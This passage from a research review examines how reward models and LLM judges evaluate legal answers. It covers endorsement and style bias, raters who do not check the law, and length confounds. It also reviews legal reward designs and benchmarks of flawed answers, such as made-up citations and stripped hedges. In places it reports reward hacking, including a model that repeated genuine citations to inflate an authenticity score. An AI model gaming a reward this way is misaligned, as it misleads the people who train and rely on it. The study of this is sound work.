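That is only partly reassuring. Each fabricated citation has an author's name, a venue and a year, and the law venues come from a ranking of law journals. The fakes therefore look like references to articles, whereas the invented authorities that trouble courts are mostly cases. The models were also responding to single claims. A judge comparing two whole answers has a different task, and may give more weight to citations when it can't tell which answer is legally better.

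An unexplained endorsement from a senior person can mislead a model even on legal questions. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added one line to multiple-choice questions from law exams, saying that an undergraduate law student, a third-year law student, a law clerk or a senior legal counsel thought the answer was, for example, B. The line gave no reasons. Gemma 3 12B answered 46% of the questions correctly without this line. When an undergraduate endorsed a wrong answer, its accuracy fell by 14.7 points. When a senior legal counsel did so, its accuracy fell by 39.7 points, to about 6%, and the model became more certain of its answers.

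The 11 models in the experiment generally followed higher-ranked sources more often, but not at every step up in rank. For example, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell more with the third-year student than with the clerk. All the models had open weights and at most 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may be harder to sway.

In the same paper, Mammen and colleagues wrote correct answers in different styles, without saying who was speaking. In the formal version, mens rea is "the requisite mental state or criminal intent necessary to establish liability". In the casual one, it's "just a fancy way of saying" that someone intended to commit the crime. They computed the average difference between the models' internal activations for the most and least expert styles, then subtracted it while a model answered questions with misleading endorsements. This made the models less likely to follow the highest-ranked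 experts. A formal style and an expert's title therefore seem to have partly the same effect inside these models. If so, a reward model built on one of them might score an answer higher for sounding like a lawyer wrote it, even when the answer mentions no lawyer, though nobody has tested this.

### Lay people and lawyers as judges of legal answers

Very little research measures the effect of citations or tone separately in law. Most studies compare whole answers, which differ in many ways at once.

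The best-known study of lay people is *Objection Overruled!* by Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), who showed UK residents 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by posts on an online forum. For each participant, half the answers came from lawyers and half from ChatGPT-4o. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

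Fifty people who didn't know who had written the answers rated the model's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. In a repeat with 78 new participants, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. Another 50 people knew the source, and their ratings showed no significant difference. In a third experiment, people guessed the source only slightly better than chance.

The model's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the result. The model's answers were also harder to read, scoring 72 on a readability index where 60 counts as very difficult, while the lawyers' scored 57. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they didn't test this by making the answers equally complex. The example questions ask for relevant UK law, and both kinds of answer supply it, so the study can't isolate the effect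 of citations. The researchers also left accuracy aside, so some participants may have preferred the model's advice because it was better.

One example in the paper suggests that this explanation doesn't hold for every question. A user says their father received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". No UK statute has that name. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which prohibits breaking a traffic order for a particular road. ChatGPT-4o repeated the wrong name and claimed that the section makes unnecessary obstruction an offence. The averages don't show how participants rated this pair, but a lay reader couldn't tell from the two answers which law is real.

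Lawyers can recognise such errors, but their judgments vary widely. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, reports that when 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide, the reliability of a single professor's marks was 0.58, where 1 would be perfect. In a German study, 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 mock exams, and the highest and lowest marks for the same exam differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

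Nagl also reports that marks for law exams rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon. The jargon result is probably the most direct evidence that a lawyerly tone impresses legal experts, but students who use more legal terms may also know more law, and some of those terms will be necessary. The handwriting result is clearer because handwriting has no bearing on whether the law is right.

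Experts can be very good at ranking answers when the differences are large. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising attorneys compared answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. According to Nagl's summary, their choices between pairs had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, but their rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15. For GPT-5.4, the correlations were 0.38 with pairs and 0.20 with the rubric. However, *JudgmentBench* created the quality levels by prompting, and the better answers were better in every respect, so the attorneys didn't have to choose between good law and good style, which is the choice that matters here.

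Model judges and legal experts often disagree when they assess the same answers, but the model's scores aren't always higher. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a legal expert and two students checked each cited provision and gave the answers an average of 2.85 out of 5 for legal adequacy. The model judge, GPT-5.4, gave them 2.32. It rated 8.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, while the human team rated 41.8% useful. A judge that is equally strict with every answer would do little harm in training, because only the differences between scores matter there.

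Model judges can also fail to tell good answers from bad ones, which is a more serious problem. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025) compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Lawyers rated GPT-4.1 mini significantly higher for factual accuracy, completeness and clarity, but a model judge found almost no difference. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), judge models consistently found GPT-4o's legal arguments the least persuasive. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and neither ranked GPT-4o last, though they also disagreed with each other. These results show that models and lawyers respond to different things, but they don't establish that citations or tone are the cause.

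The Polish appeals-board exam in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* comes closer, because the examining committee marked law and language separately. The committee gave every model zero points for its use of legal provisions in the written test, but noted that the models did exceptionally well on style and language. According to Nagl, the committee failed three model-written judgments with 8 to 37 points out of 100, while the overgenerous model judge described earlier gave them 85 to 90. The experts evidently did not let polished style hide bad law. Three judgments are too few to show how often experts manage this, and raters who only pick the better of two answers don't score law and language separately.

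A few studies collect both preferences and ratings of legal soundness. In *Thomson* (2026), experts compared anonymised answers to legal tasks, recorded which one they preferred overall, and separately rated whether each was legally sound. Such data can show how often experts prefer the less legally sound answer. To find out whether citations or formal wording cause that preference, researchers would still need to run the two-way test separately for each, with lawyers and lay people as judges.

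## How do these preferences get into the reward?

A preference for lawyerly answers can enter a reward in two ways. The reward model can learn it from labels, if the people or models comparing answers judge them by appearance. Or a developer can write it into the reward, usually by adding points for features of good legal writing, such as properly formatted citations.

### Raters who don't look up the law

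Imagine a dataset in which every pair resembles the tenant's, with a plain answer that is right and a lawyerly one that is wrong. A rater looks up the law with probability *q* and then always chooses the right answer. Otherwise the rater goes by appearance and picks the lawyerly answer 70% of the time. The wrong answer then wins with probability

$$P(\text{wrong answer wins}) = 0.7\,(1 - q)$$

The wrong answer wins more than half of comparisons whenever *q* is below 1 − 0.5/0.7, or about 0.29. So even if raters look up the law for a quarter of the questions, the wrong answer still usually wins. At *q* = 0.2 it wins 56% of comparisons, and a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula scores it higher than the correct answer by ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24.

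The threshold depends on the assumed 70%. If raters who don't check pick the lawyerly answer 60% of the time, the wrong answer wins more often than the right one only when *q* is below 0.17. If they pick it 90% of the time, the threshold rises to 0.44. If they choose at random, even a little checking keeps the right answer ahead. So carelessness reverses the preference only when careless raters tend to favor the lawyerly answer.

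Collecting more labels doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the 0.24 more precise. At *q* = 0.2, taking the majority of three independent votes raises the wrong answer's share of wins from 56% to 59%. Majority voting helps once raters check often enough. At *q* = 0.4, it cuts the wrong answer's share from 42% to 38%.

### Citations and correct law in the same answer

Real datasets also contain pairs in which the lawyerly answer is the right one, but these pairs don't show why raters chose it. In the simple score used earlier, *r* = *aL* + *bC*, where *L* stands for correct legal content and *C* for a citation, an answer with both beats an answer with neither by *a* + *b*. The same raters, at *q* = 0.2, would choose the first 76% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7), which makes *a* + *b* about 1.15. If all the pairs are of this kind, training can determine only the sum, so a model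 that gives all 1.15 points to correct law fits the data exactly as well as one that gives them all to the citation, though the two would rank the tenant's answers in opposite orders.

How training splits the credit between citations and correct law depends partly on how easy each is to detect. In a linear model whose weights all start at zero, each weight grows in proportion to the strength of its signal, and the score then multiplies the weight by the signal again. A citation signal three times as strong as the signal for correct law would therefore get nine times the credit, or 1.04 points against 0.12. Real reward models are more complicated, but section signs and case names are surely easier to detect than a wrong deadline.

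Pairs in which one answer has the correct law and the other has the citation would train the reward model to favour correct law, if raters labelled them correctly. But raters who don't check tend to get these pairs wrong. At *q* = 0.2, their labels give *b* − *a* = 0.24. Together with the sum *a* + *b* = 1.15, that gives *a* = 0.46 and *b* = 0.70, whatever the mix of the two kinds of pair. The reward model gives some weight to correct law but more to the citation. If raters checked half the time, *a* would be 1.18 and *b* 0.56, so correct law would get more weight.

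Nobody seems to have measured these quantities in a legal dataset. The closest evidence is from general preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from Skywork, a dataset that many open reward models use. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time, a slight preference equivalent to a score gap of 0.18. They chose the answer with a list or similar layout 65.5% of the time when the other had none.

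The researchers then tested four reward models trained on this collection, using pairs in which a language model had rewritten an answer to exaggerate one feature. In one example of jargon, a sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure was rewritten to mention "hemodynamic homeostasis". The reward models' choices differed from the majority of three human judges in more than half of the jargon pairs. Across five features (jargon, structure, length, flattery and vagueness), the average correlation was +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

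One explanation is that jargon in the training data often came with other qualities that annotators liked, so the reward models learned to score jargon itself highly. The results are consistent with this but don't prove it, because the annotators of the training data and the judges of the rewritten pairs saw different questions.

### A legal dataset that rewarded length

In law, Franzone and colleagues ran into a similar problem with data they built themselves. They wanted a reward model that prefers answers grounded in retrieved documents, or a refusal when the documents don't contain the answer. Their benchmark is also called LegalRewardBench but is unrelated to the Chinese one by Huang and colleagues. It starts from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia.

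Each question appears in six versions, nearly always with ten passages from a reference work. Three versions include the passage that supports the answer, along with nine distractors. The other three contain only distractors, none of them from the supporting passage's topic. In each group of three, one version has distractors chosen at random, one by keyword search and one by a search by meaning. Four language models answered every version, which produced 2,400 answers.

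The researchers turned these answers into preference pairs by comparing every two answers to the same version under a fixed hierarchy. If the supporting passage is present, an attempt to answer beats a refusal. Between two attempts, the one more faithful to the passages wins. Correctness decides only if they tie on faithfulness, and completeness only if they tie on both. A faithful answer that gets the law wrong therefore beats a correct one with an unsupported side remark. If the supporting passage is missing, a refusal beats an attempt and nothing else counts. Discarding ties left 1,220 pairs from 3,600 comparisons.

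| What decided the pair | Pairs | Average length of preferred answer (tokens) | Average length of rejected answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering when the passage is there | 610 | 93.9 | 10.6 |
| Refusing when it is missing | 347 | 11.9 | 104.3 |
| Faithfulness (169), correctness (56) or completeness (38) | 263 | 76.6 | 78.4 |

A token is a word or part of a word. Almost four in five pairs are about whether to answer at all, and fewer than one in twenty are about legal correctness. The refusals are so short that a model could get about 64% of the pairs in the top two rows right by always choosing the longer answer, without reading the passages.

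Length also affects the score itself. Most of the models in this study have no scoring layer, so an answer's score is the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. Each token adds a negative number, so longer answers tend to score lower. If each token contributes −0.5 on average, a refusal of 10 tokens scores −5 and an answer of 100 tokens scores −50. The researchers used this sum in training with Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), a method that raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, but for the legal test they divided it by the number of tokens.

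In another version of the legal data, a language model had rewritten the short answers so that both answers in a pair were similar in length. The table shows how often two models preferred the right answer after training on different data. The general pairs come from ContextualJudgeBench, a non-legal benchmark on grounded answers.

| Training data | Ministral 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 61.8% |
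| Legal pairs | 61.9% | 63.6% |
| General pairs | 67.6% | 66.4% |
| General and legal pairs | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Length-balanced legal pairs | 81.8% | 81.1% |
| General and length-balanced legal pairs | 84.9% | 81.4% |

The models learned very little from the original legal pairs, less than from general pairs with no law in them. Training on the same legal questions with balanced answer lengths raised Ministral's accuracy by 22.5 points, and adding the general pairs brought the gain to 25.6 points.

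Length alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because the rewriting changed more than length. When the preferred answer was a short refusal, the rewriting model expanded it to two or three sentences. But when the rejected answer was a short refusal, the model was told to ignore the passages and replace it with a confident answer from general knowledge. As a result, the rewritten pairs no longer include a rejected refusal. Because the test pairs were rewritten in the same way, a model could get every pair in the table's "refusing" row right by always preferring a refusal.

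Balancing the legal data made no visible difference on the general benchmark, which the researchers did not rewrite. Ministral scored 73.7% after training on general pairs plus the original legal pairs, and 72.7% when the legal pairs were balanced for length. The model trained on the balanced pairs still chose an answer over a needless refusal in 93% of the relevant question-answering pairs, so it hadn't learned to prefer refusals everywhere.

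Results on 500 yes-or-no questions about US housing statutes are better evidence that training taught the model to read the passages, because length can hardly matter there. Before training, Ministral preferred "Yes" almost every time, so it was right on 100% of the questions whose answer was yes and 0.3% of those whose answer was no. After training, it was right on 60.7% and 74.2%, respectively. But two larger Qwen models improved by less than three points overall, and the gain on 117 bar exam questions was too small to mean much.

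A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, assigned the labels, using the experts' answers as a reference for correctness and completeness. No lawyer checked them. When three other models labelled the same answers, 91.7% of the preferences stayed the same and 1.2% reversed. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one model's quirks, though all four could share a mistake about Victorian law.

### Rewards that pay for form by design

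Developers who write a reward themselves can decide how much weight to give form. Sahoo and Shenk argue that surface features can't capture what separates a great brief from a bad one, including sound argument and correct citations. But form is much easier to check, and most published legal rewards include some measure of it. *LegalOne* (2026), for example, describes training in which early tasks reward brief answers and later ones mildly reward more detailed, well-structured arguments.

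*Unilaw-R1*, *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* and *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also each present a design for Chinese law, with formulas and at least some tests of its parts.

| Design | Pays for form | Mixes form and substance | Pays for substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unilaw-R1* | Tags around the reasoning and the answer | "Legal validity", which covers citation style, accurate article numbers and the analysis of each option | The right exam answer |
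| *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* | Tags, machine-readable structure, citation format, formal style | None | Task score, genuine statutes, statutes that support the conclusion |
| Cai and colleagues | Style, meaning closeness to the language of real judgments | Element, which includes how specifically an answer cites statutes, and Chain, which covers the order, completeness, correctness and non-redundancy of the reasoning | No separate part |

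*Unilaw-R1* is a 7-billion-parameter model for multiple-choice law exams. Its reward is

$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{validity}}$$

Accuracy and format are each scored 0 or 1, and a language model rates validity as 0, 1 or 2. A wrong answer can get a total reward of at most 0.3, while a right one gets at least 0.9 even if it is badly presented.

The validity score can still determine which answer GRPO favors when every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose four properly formatted answers all pick the wrong option, and only one has the full law names and tidy citations needed for a validity score of 2. The rewards are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and GRPO gives the tidy answer as large an advantage as it gave the cited answer to the tenant. Such groups may be fairly common. The model got 33.3% of the test questions right before reinforcement learning. If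 the training questions are equally hard, at least about a fifth of all groups of four will contain only wrong answers.

*Unilaw-R1* reports that adding the validity reward to the other two sped up learning and raised accuracy on the exam questions. The paper doesn't test the validity criteria separately, so the improvement could come from accurate article numbers, the option-by-option analysis or something else. The judge is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Unilaw-R1 started from, and it probably has many of the same gaps in legal knowledge.

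### Switching rewards on and off

*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* keeps form and substance apart. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{primary}} + \sum_{i=1}^{6} \alpha_i R_i$$

The primary reward is the score on the legal task, for example how well the cited statutes match those in the real judgment. The six auxiliary rewards are the other items in the table, and each α is a switch set to 0 or 1.

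The citation-format reward is 1 if the answer cites at least one statute and all its statute citations are in the standard format, and 0 otherwise. An answer can therefore score 1 while citing the wrong statute, and a correct answer with no citations scores 0. Gemini 3 Pro scores style, giving 1 for formal, neutral and objective language, 0.5 if there are minor lapses, and 0 for informal or emotional writing. Neither reward depends on whether the answer is legally correct. Gemini 3 Pro also gives 1, 0.5 or 0 for how well the cited statutes support the conclusion, which comes much closer to measuring legal correctness.

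Training uses only one auxiliary reward at a time. When the score on a separate set of development questions stops improving, the training program goes back to the best version of the model so far and switches to the next reward. The table gives average scores on ChJGBench, a benchmark of 3,462 real Chinese cases.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.7667 |
| Primary reward only | 0.7684 |
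| Primary reward and all six auxiliary rewards throughout | 0.7671 |
| Auxiliary rewards one at a time, without going back | 0.7718 |
| Auxiliary rewards one at a time, with going back | 0.7786 |

Leaving all six rewards on gained almost nothing over supervised training; the improvement came with the schedule. None of these runs leaves out just one auxiliary reward, so they don't show what effect the rewards for citation format and formal style had.

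When tested on its own, the authenticity reward sharply raised the share of genuine citations, with almost no gain on the legal task. The model did this by repeating citations. Citations per answer rose from 3.18 to 12.46, and the average number of mentions of each correct, relevant statute rose from 1.21 to 4.87. The reward is the proportion of citations that are genuine, so repeating real ones raises the score even if the invented ones remain. For example, an answer with two real citations and one invented one scores 0.67, and repeating a real citation nine more times raises the score to 0.92.

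With the schedule, the model averaged 4.27 citations per answer and scored 0.761 for authenticity, compared with 0.934 when the reward stayed on throughout. It scored slightly higher for applying the right statutes, at 0.681 compared with 0.669.

### A style reward and the models trained on it

Cai and colleagues turned written criteria into training data for reward models, so their work combines both routes. Their Style score compares an answer with 1,000 real Chinese judgments:

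$$R_{\text{Style}} = -\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{d_k}{s_k}$$

Each *d* is the answer's distance from the judgments on one feature, and *s* puts the five distances on a common scale. The features are the mix of legal terms, the mix of emotive words, the frequency of conjunctions, the length of sentences (64.7 characters on average in the judgments) and the use of common word sequences. An answer that keeps repeating one legal term moves away from the judgments and loses points, whereas a simple count of legal terms wouldn't penalize it. But the formula uses neither the question nor the law, so a judgment for the wrong party can score as well as one for the right party.

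For the Element score, a language model rates how an answer handles the parties, the facts, the statutes and the decision, without seeing a reference answer. Under the statute criterion, "according to relevant law" earns very little, a law's name with an article number earns a high score, and adding the content of the rule earns the highest. The model is also instructed to penalise unsupported content, but it isn't given the text of the law, so it has to rely on memory to notice that a specific citation is wrong.

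One experiment used the Element score to select among five models' answers to each of 3,000 legal tasks with known solutions, such as identifying the charge or calculating a sum of money. The five models averaged 49.63 on the tasks, while the answers selected with the full Element score averaged 60.27. Selecting by the statute criterion alone gave 59.95, but selecting by the parties criterion alone did no better than the models' average. Specific citations were evidently a good sign of a better answer here. However, these models hadn't trained on the criterion, so they hadn't learned to produce specific citations just to raise the score.

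The researchers then turned the scores into preference pairs and used the Bradley-Terry formula to train a family of reward models, called LexRM, on them. On the same 3,000 tasks, the Element version of LexRM scored 66.32. A general-purpose reward model from Skywork scored slightly higher, at 68.04, without any of the legal criteria.

Finally, they used LexRM to train policies based on Qwen3-8B. The next table compares LexRM with a simpler reward based on overlap with a reference text for Style and on a correct final answer for Element and Chain. Each column has its own scale.

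| Stage | Style (out of 10) | Element | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 3.08 | 57.78 | 53.55 |
| After supervised training | 7.32 | 60.62 | 55.99 |
| Then GRPO with the simpler reward | 8.43 | 60.86 | 55.29 |
| Then GRPO with LexRM | 8.54 | 66.66 | 56.40 |

The Element result is evidence against distrusting all such rewards. LexRM's criteria partly reward how specific a citation looks, yet it improved accuracy on tasks with known solutions by much more than a reward for correct final answers did. The exception was predicting which statutes apply, where the reward for correct answers produced the higher score, 80.45 against 78.64. On Chain, the total score rose, but the score for legal basis fell from 42.10 in the untrained model to 39.55, and the whole drop occurred during supervised training.

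Cai and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of the three dimensions and tested each policy only on its own dimension. The Style policy learned to write much more like a Chinese court, but they didn't test whether its answers became more legally correct or less so.

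## How often do existing reward models prefer the legally worse answer?

On RewardHackBench, eight open reward models preferred the flawed answer, or scored both answers equally, in 17% to 34% of the pairs about law, policy and compliance. On the Chinese LegalRewardBench by Huang and colleagues, six scalar reward models preferred the worse answer in 22% to 37% of pairs. Neither range measures how often a reward model goes wrong in real training, because the researchers built or selected pairs to be difficult but still have a clear winner.

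### Flaws made to order

RewardHackBench has 784 pairs from professional fields and 419 general ones from an older benchmark. For the professional pairs, the two New York attorneys worked from model-written examples and existing legal test questions. GPT-5-mini then inserted the flaws, with instructions to keep each answer's length and structure. Three US law students reviewed every pair under the attorneys' supervision and could accept, revise or reject it. They checked that the sound answer was correct and that the flawed one was fluent and plausible, so that clumsy writing wouldn't reveal which was flawed.

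Liu and colleagues used 30% of the professional pairs to develop a way to repair the reward models and tested on the other 548. The table shows the gold-preference rate, which is the share of matched pairs in which the reward model scores the sound answer above the flawed one. A model that chose at random would get about 50%.

| Flaw | What the rewrite does | Lowest of 8 models | Highest | Average |
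|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up sources | Cites invented US cases | 34% | 98% | 77% |
| Legalese padding | Keeps the holding but puts it in heavier legal language | 61% | 87% | 78% |
| Citation inflation | Adds citations that don't support the answer, such as famous cases from another area of law | 46% | 96% | 71% |
| Missing elements | Leaves out one element of a legal test | 46% | 79% | 62% |
| Burden inversion | Gives the burden of proof to the wrong party | 87% | 100% | 97% |
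| User-aligned reasoning | Bends the reasoning towards what the user seems to want | 51% | 99% | 84% |
| Safety disclaimers | Replaces the answer with disclaimers | 64% | 99% | 87% |
| Hedge stripping | Removes words such as "likely" and "generally" | 21% | 77% | 60% |

Reward models vary widely in how often they prefer an answer that relies on fake authority. In the 62 pairs with made-up sources, InternLM2 with 20 billion parameters preferred the sound answer 61 times (98%), while the smallest model, a Skywork model with 0.6 billion, did so only 21 times (34%). GRM, with 3 billion, scored 44%, and the other five scored between 84% and 94%.

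No model scored above 79% on either missing elements or removed hedges, and seven of the eight scored below 70% on missing elements. Detecting an omission requires identifying, for example, that the legal test has four elements and the answer covers only three. An inverted burden of proof, by contrast, is a false statement in the answer itself. Six models got all 70 pairs with that flaw right, which suggests that reward models respond to legal content, or at least to a sentence that conflicts with the rest of the answer.

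GRM's result on hedges is the worst in the table. It preferred the overconfident answer in 55 of 70 test pairs, and in all 20 of the hedge pairs reserved for extracting the repair. Yet GRM ranked 23rd on the general RewardBench leaderboard in September 2025, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), and the older 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which scored 63% on hedges, ranked 11th.

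Language models that act as judges have a similar weakness. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) edited scientific claims and asked seven model judges whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Human annotators had established which edits should change the verdict. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit changed only the wording, but they changed it only 31.9% of the time when an edit changed how well the evidence supported the claim. All seven were better at noticing that a claim covered more situations than at noticing that it sounded more certain, as it does when a hedge is removed. The average difference was 12 percentage points.

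Larger models don't reliably score higher. The 20-billion-parameter version of InternLM2 scores higher than the 1.8-billion-parameter version on user-aligned reasoning (91% versus 51%) and missing elements (61% versus 46%), but lower on citation inflation (79% versus 96%).

### Why a high score can mislead

The example pair that Liu and colleagues print shows why these rates should be read with care. The tenant with mould and broken heating, mentioned earlier, asks about defences, procedural steps and the factors that courts consider. The sound answer has about 120 words and no citations, and 35 of those words cover procedure, such as filing a timely response and attending hearings. The flawed answer has about 127 words and drops almost all of the procedural advice to make room for two citations.

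A reward model could therefore prefer the sound answer because it covers everything the tenant asked, without detecting anything wrong with the citations. It could also prefer it because the model penalises citations in general. The three-version comparison described earlier would separate these explanations, but each question in RewardHackBench has only two answers. For example, the small InternLM2 had the second-highest score on made-up sources (94%) and the highest on citation inflation (96%), but the lowest on missing elements. It may be good at recognising bad citations, but its other results don't suggest much legal knowledge.

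In the legalese-padding pairs, both answers state the same holding, so a reward model that prefers the padded answer shows a preference for jargon but not for incorrect law. Excluding these pairs barely changes the overall range, which becomes 16% to 34%.

Length is harder to rule out as an explanation. The flawed answers average only 1% more words than the sound ones, but reward models process text as tokens, and a citation such as "247 A.3d 711" is three words that split into many tokens. In the pairs reserved for extracting the repair, answers with made-up or inflated citations were 28 to 44 tokens longer on average, depending on how the reward model splits text. A model that prefers longer answers would therefore appear to favor bad citations, while one that prefers shorter answers would appear to detect them. Most hedge pairs differ by five tokens or fewer, so the poor results there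 are more trustworthy.

Attempts to control for length can also make a benchmark favor shorter answers. RewardBench required preferred answers to be no longer than rejected ones, and Chen and colleagues found that choosing the shorter answer was right in 59.7% of the resulting pairs.

The numbers of pairs are small, so the rates are imprecise. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model chose the sound answer in 53 of 62 pairs with made-up sources, or 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 75% to 92%. Most of the differences between models in the middle of the ranking could be chance. Of the 64 combinations of model and flaw, six have a rate below 50%, but only two have an interval entirely below 50%: GRM on hedges (13% to 32%) and the smallest Skywork model on made-up sources (23% to 46%). The other four rates are also consistent with guessing.

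### Chinese legal tasks with human-checked labels

The pairs in LegalRewardBench (Huang et al.) contain mistakes that language models made on their own, whereas GPT-5-mini deliberately wrote the flaws in RewardHackBench's professional pairs. About 30 models answered questions from 41 types of task, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Legal annotators wrote a rubric for each question, based on its reference answer. A fixed rule scored the answers for three types of task, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the rest. Huang and colleagues paired answers whose scores clearly differed, had one of five master's students in law check each pair, and kept only the pairs where the student agreed with the automatic preference. The benchmark of the same name by Franzone and colleagues has no such human check.

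The legally worse answers vary in how wrong they are. In one published example, the question asks for article 22 of China's Family Education Promotion Law, and the rejected answer is plainly wrong because it recites different duties of parents. In another, the real sentence for practising medicine without a licence was 16 months. The chosen answer predicts 18 months and the rejected one 30, so both are wrong but the chosen one is closer. In a third, about an unpaid fine, the chosen answer gives the surcharge as 3% a day, while the rejected one mentions only "a specified proportion", which is vague but hardly false.

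The next table, which excludes ties, compares the best prompted judge and the best scalar reward model with the rate at which two people agreed with each other.

| Type of task | Pairs | Two people agreed | Claude Opus 4.7 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 306 | 76% | 91.8% | 77.1% |
| Understanding | 228 | 78% | 81.4% | 70.6% |
| Analysis | 377 | 65% | 87.0% | 84.1% |
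| Decision | 296 | 89% | 87.5% | 79.7% |
| Writing | 124 | 96% | 82.7% | 72.6% |
| All | 1,331 | 84% | 86.9% | 78.1% |

Human agreement limits what these accuracies can mean. Suppose that two annotators make mistakes independently and that each is right with probability *h*. They then agree with probability

$$a = h^2 + (1 - h)^2$$

The 65% agreement on analysis tasks corresponds to an *h* of about 0.77, so a judge that always knew the better answer would match one such annotator's labels only 77% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 could reach 87% because the filter had already removed pairs on which the student and the automatic score disagreed. Its accuracy measures how well it matches the remaining labels, and doesn't show that it judges legal analysis better than a law student does.

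The agreement figures are rough, since they come from a second check of only 5% of the pairs. The 96% agreement for writing may also be too high. Annotators of writing tasks could read the automatic scorer's reasons, so two annotators may have agreed partly because they had read the same explanation.

Unlike RewardHackBench, this benchmark doesn't try to match the chosen and rejected answers for length. The chosen answers are a third longer on average, and nearly twice as long in the decision tasks. The longer answers may well have been better, but a model that favors length would score higher here regardless of its legal knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that predictors using only surface form could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public preference datasets. A similar test on the Chinese pairs would show how much of a reward model's score of 70% or 78% requires legal judgment.

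Two other worries seem less serious. Gemini scored most of the answers, so the labels could favour judges from the same family, but Gemini 3 Flash finished behind two Claude models and GPT-5.5. In pairs where a judge had written one of the answers, Huang and colleagues found that judges chose their own answers less often than those answers were labelled better, so self-preference probably didn't inflate the scores.

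### What helps a judge, and what doesn't

Huang and colleagues gave five judges the reference answer along with the two candidates. In a separate test, they asked each judge to write its own rubric before comparing the answers.

| Judge | No help | With reference answer | With its own rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.85% | 91.81% | 85.99% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.65% | 83.43% | 71.83% |
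| GPT-5.2 | 80.54% | 88.73% | 80.73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.84% | 86.14% | 78.21% |
| GPT-4o | 74.61% | 79.30% | 75.88% |

The reference answer helped every judge overall. With it, the open model Qwen3-14B came within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 working without one. Part of the gain comes from the benchmark's design, because the rubrics used to label the better answer were based on the reference answers. In 137 of the 296 decision pairs, the task is to predict a prison sentence, and the automatic score depends only on the distance from the real one. A judge given the real sentence of 16 months can choose between predictions of 18 and 30 months by subtraction. The reference answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on the decision tasks from 87.5% to 96.1%. On writing tasks, where many different drafts can be good, it lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5.

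Four of the judges scored about the same when they used rubrics they had written themselves, but Kimi K2.5 scored almost nine points lower. Huang and colleagues suggest that these rubrics tend to list general virtues such as clarity and completeness, while human-written ones list the legal points an answer must contain. Letting a judge reason before giving its verdict usually raised its score, but often by only about a point.

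The best general models scored higher than every fine-tuned reward model, and Huang and colleagues recommend using them as judges. But they are also much larger than most of the reward models tested. For five of the scalar reward models, Huang and colleagues also prompted a general model of the same family and size as a judge, and four of the five reward models scored higher than their counterparts. The 3-billion Skywork model based on Llama 3.2 scored 71.4%, while Llama 3.2 3B itself scored 56.2%. The Skywork model based on Qwen3-8B scored 78.1%, compared with 75.7% for its counterpart. Training on general preferences therefore seems to help a small model with legal comparisons, but not enough to match a large one.

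Training on legal preferences had mixed results. Huang and colleagues collected about 39,000 pairs, mostly from judicial exams, with GPT-5.2 scoring the answers against references. Qwen3-8B scored 75.7% before this training, 73.0% after it as a scalar reward model, and 79.0% after it as a judge that writes out its verdicts. The untrained model scored 82.3% when shown the reference answers. The older Qwen2.5-7B gained more, rising from 65.8% to 72.6% as a scalar model and 70.8% as a judge, but its scalar version did just as well with a subset of 6,000 pairs. LegalOne-8B, a model specialised in Chinese law, scored 83.5% on knowledge tasks but 54.8% on writing, close to guessing, which suggests that knowing the law doesn't guarantee that a model can tell which of two legal documents is better.

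Three reward models were tested on both benchmarks, and they ranked in the same order on each. The 3-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 82% on the professional pairs in RewardHackBench and 71% on the Chinese pairs, the older 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 80% and 67%, and the small InternLM2 scored 74% and 63%. Three models are too few to establish much, but InternLM2's results show that a reward model can do extremely well on fake citations and still judge legal answers poorly overall.

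Accuracy on the Chinese pairs also predicted which judges were most useful for best-of-4 selection, the experiment with Qwen3-4B described earlier. Ten judges selected answers, and Spearman's rank correlation compares their order there with their order on the benchmark:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$
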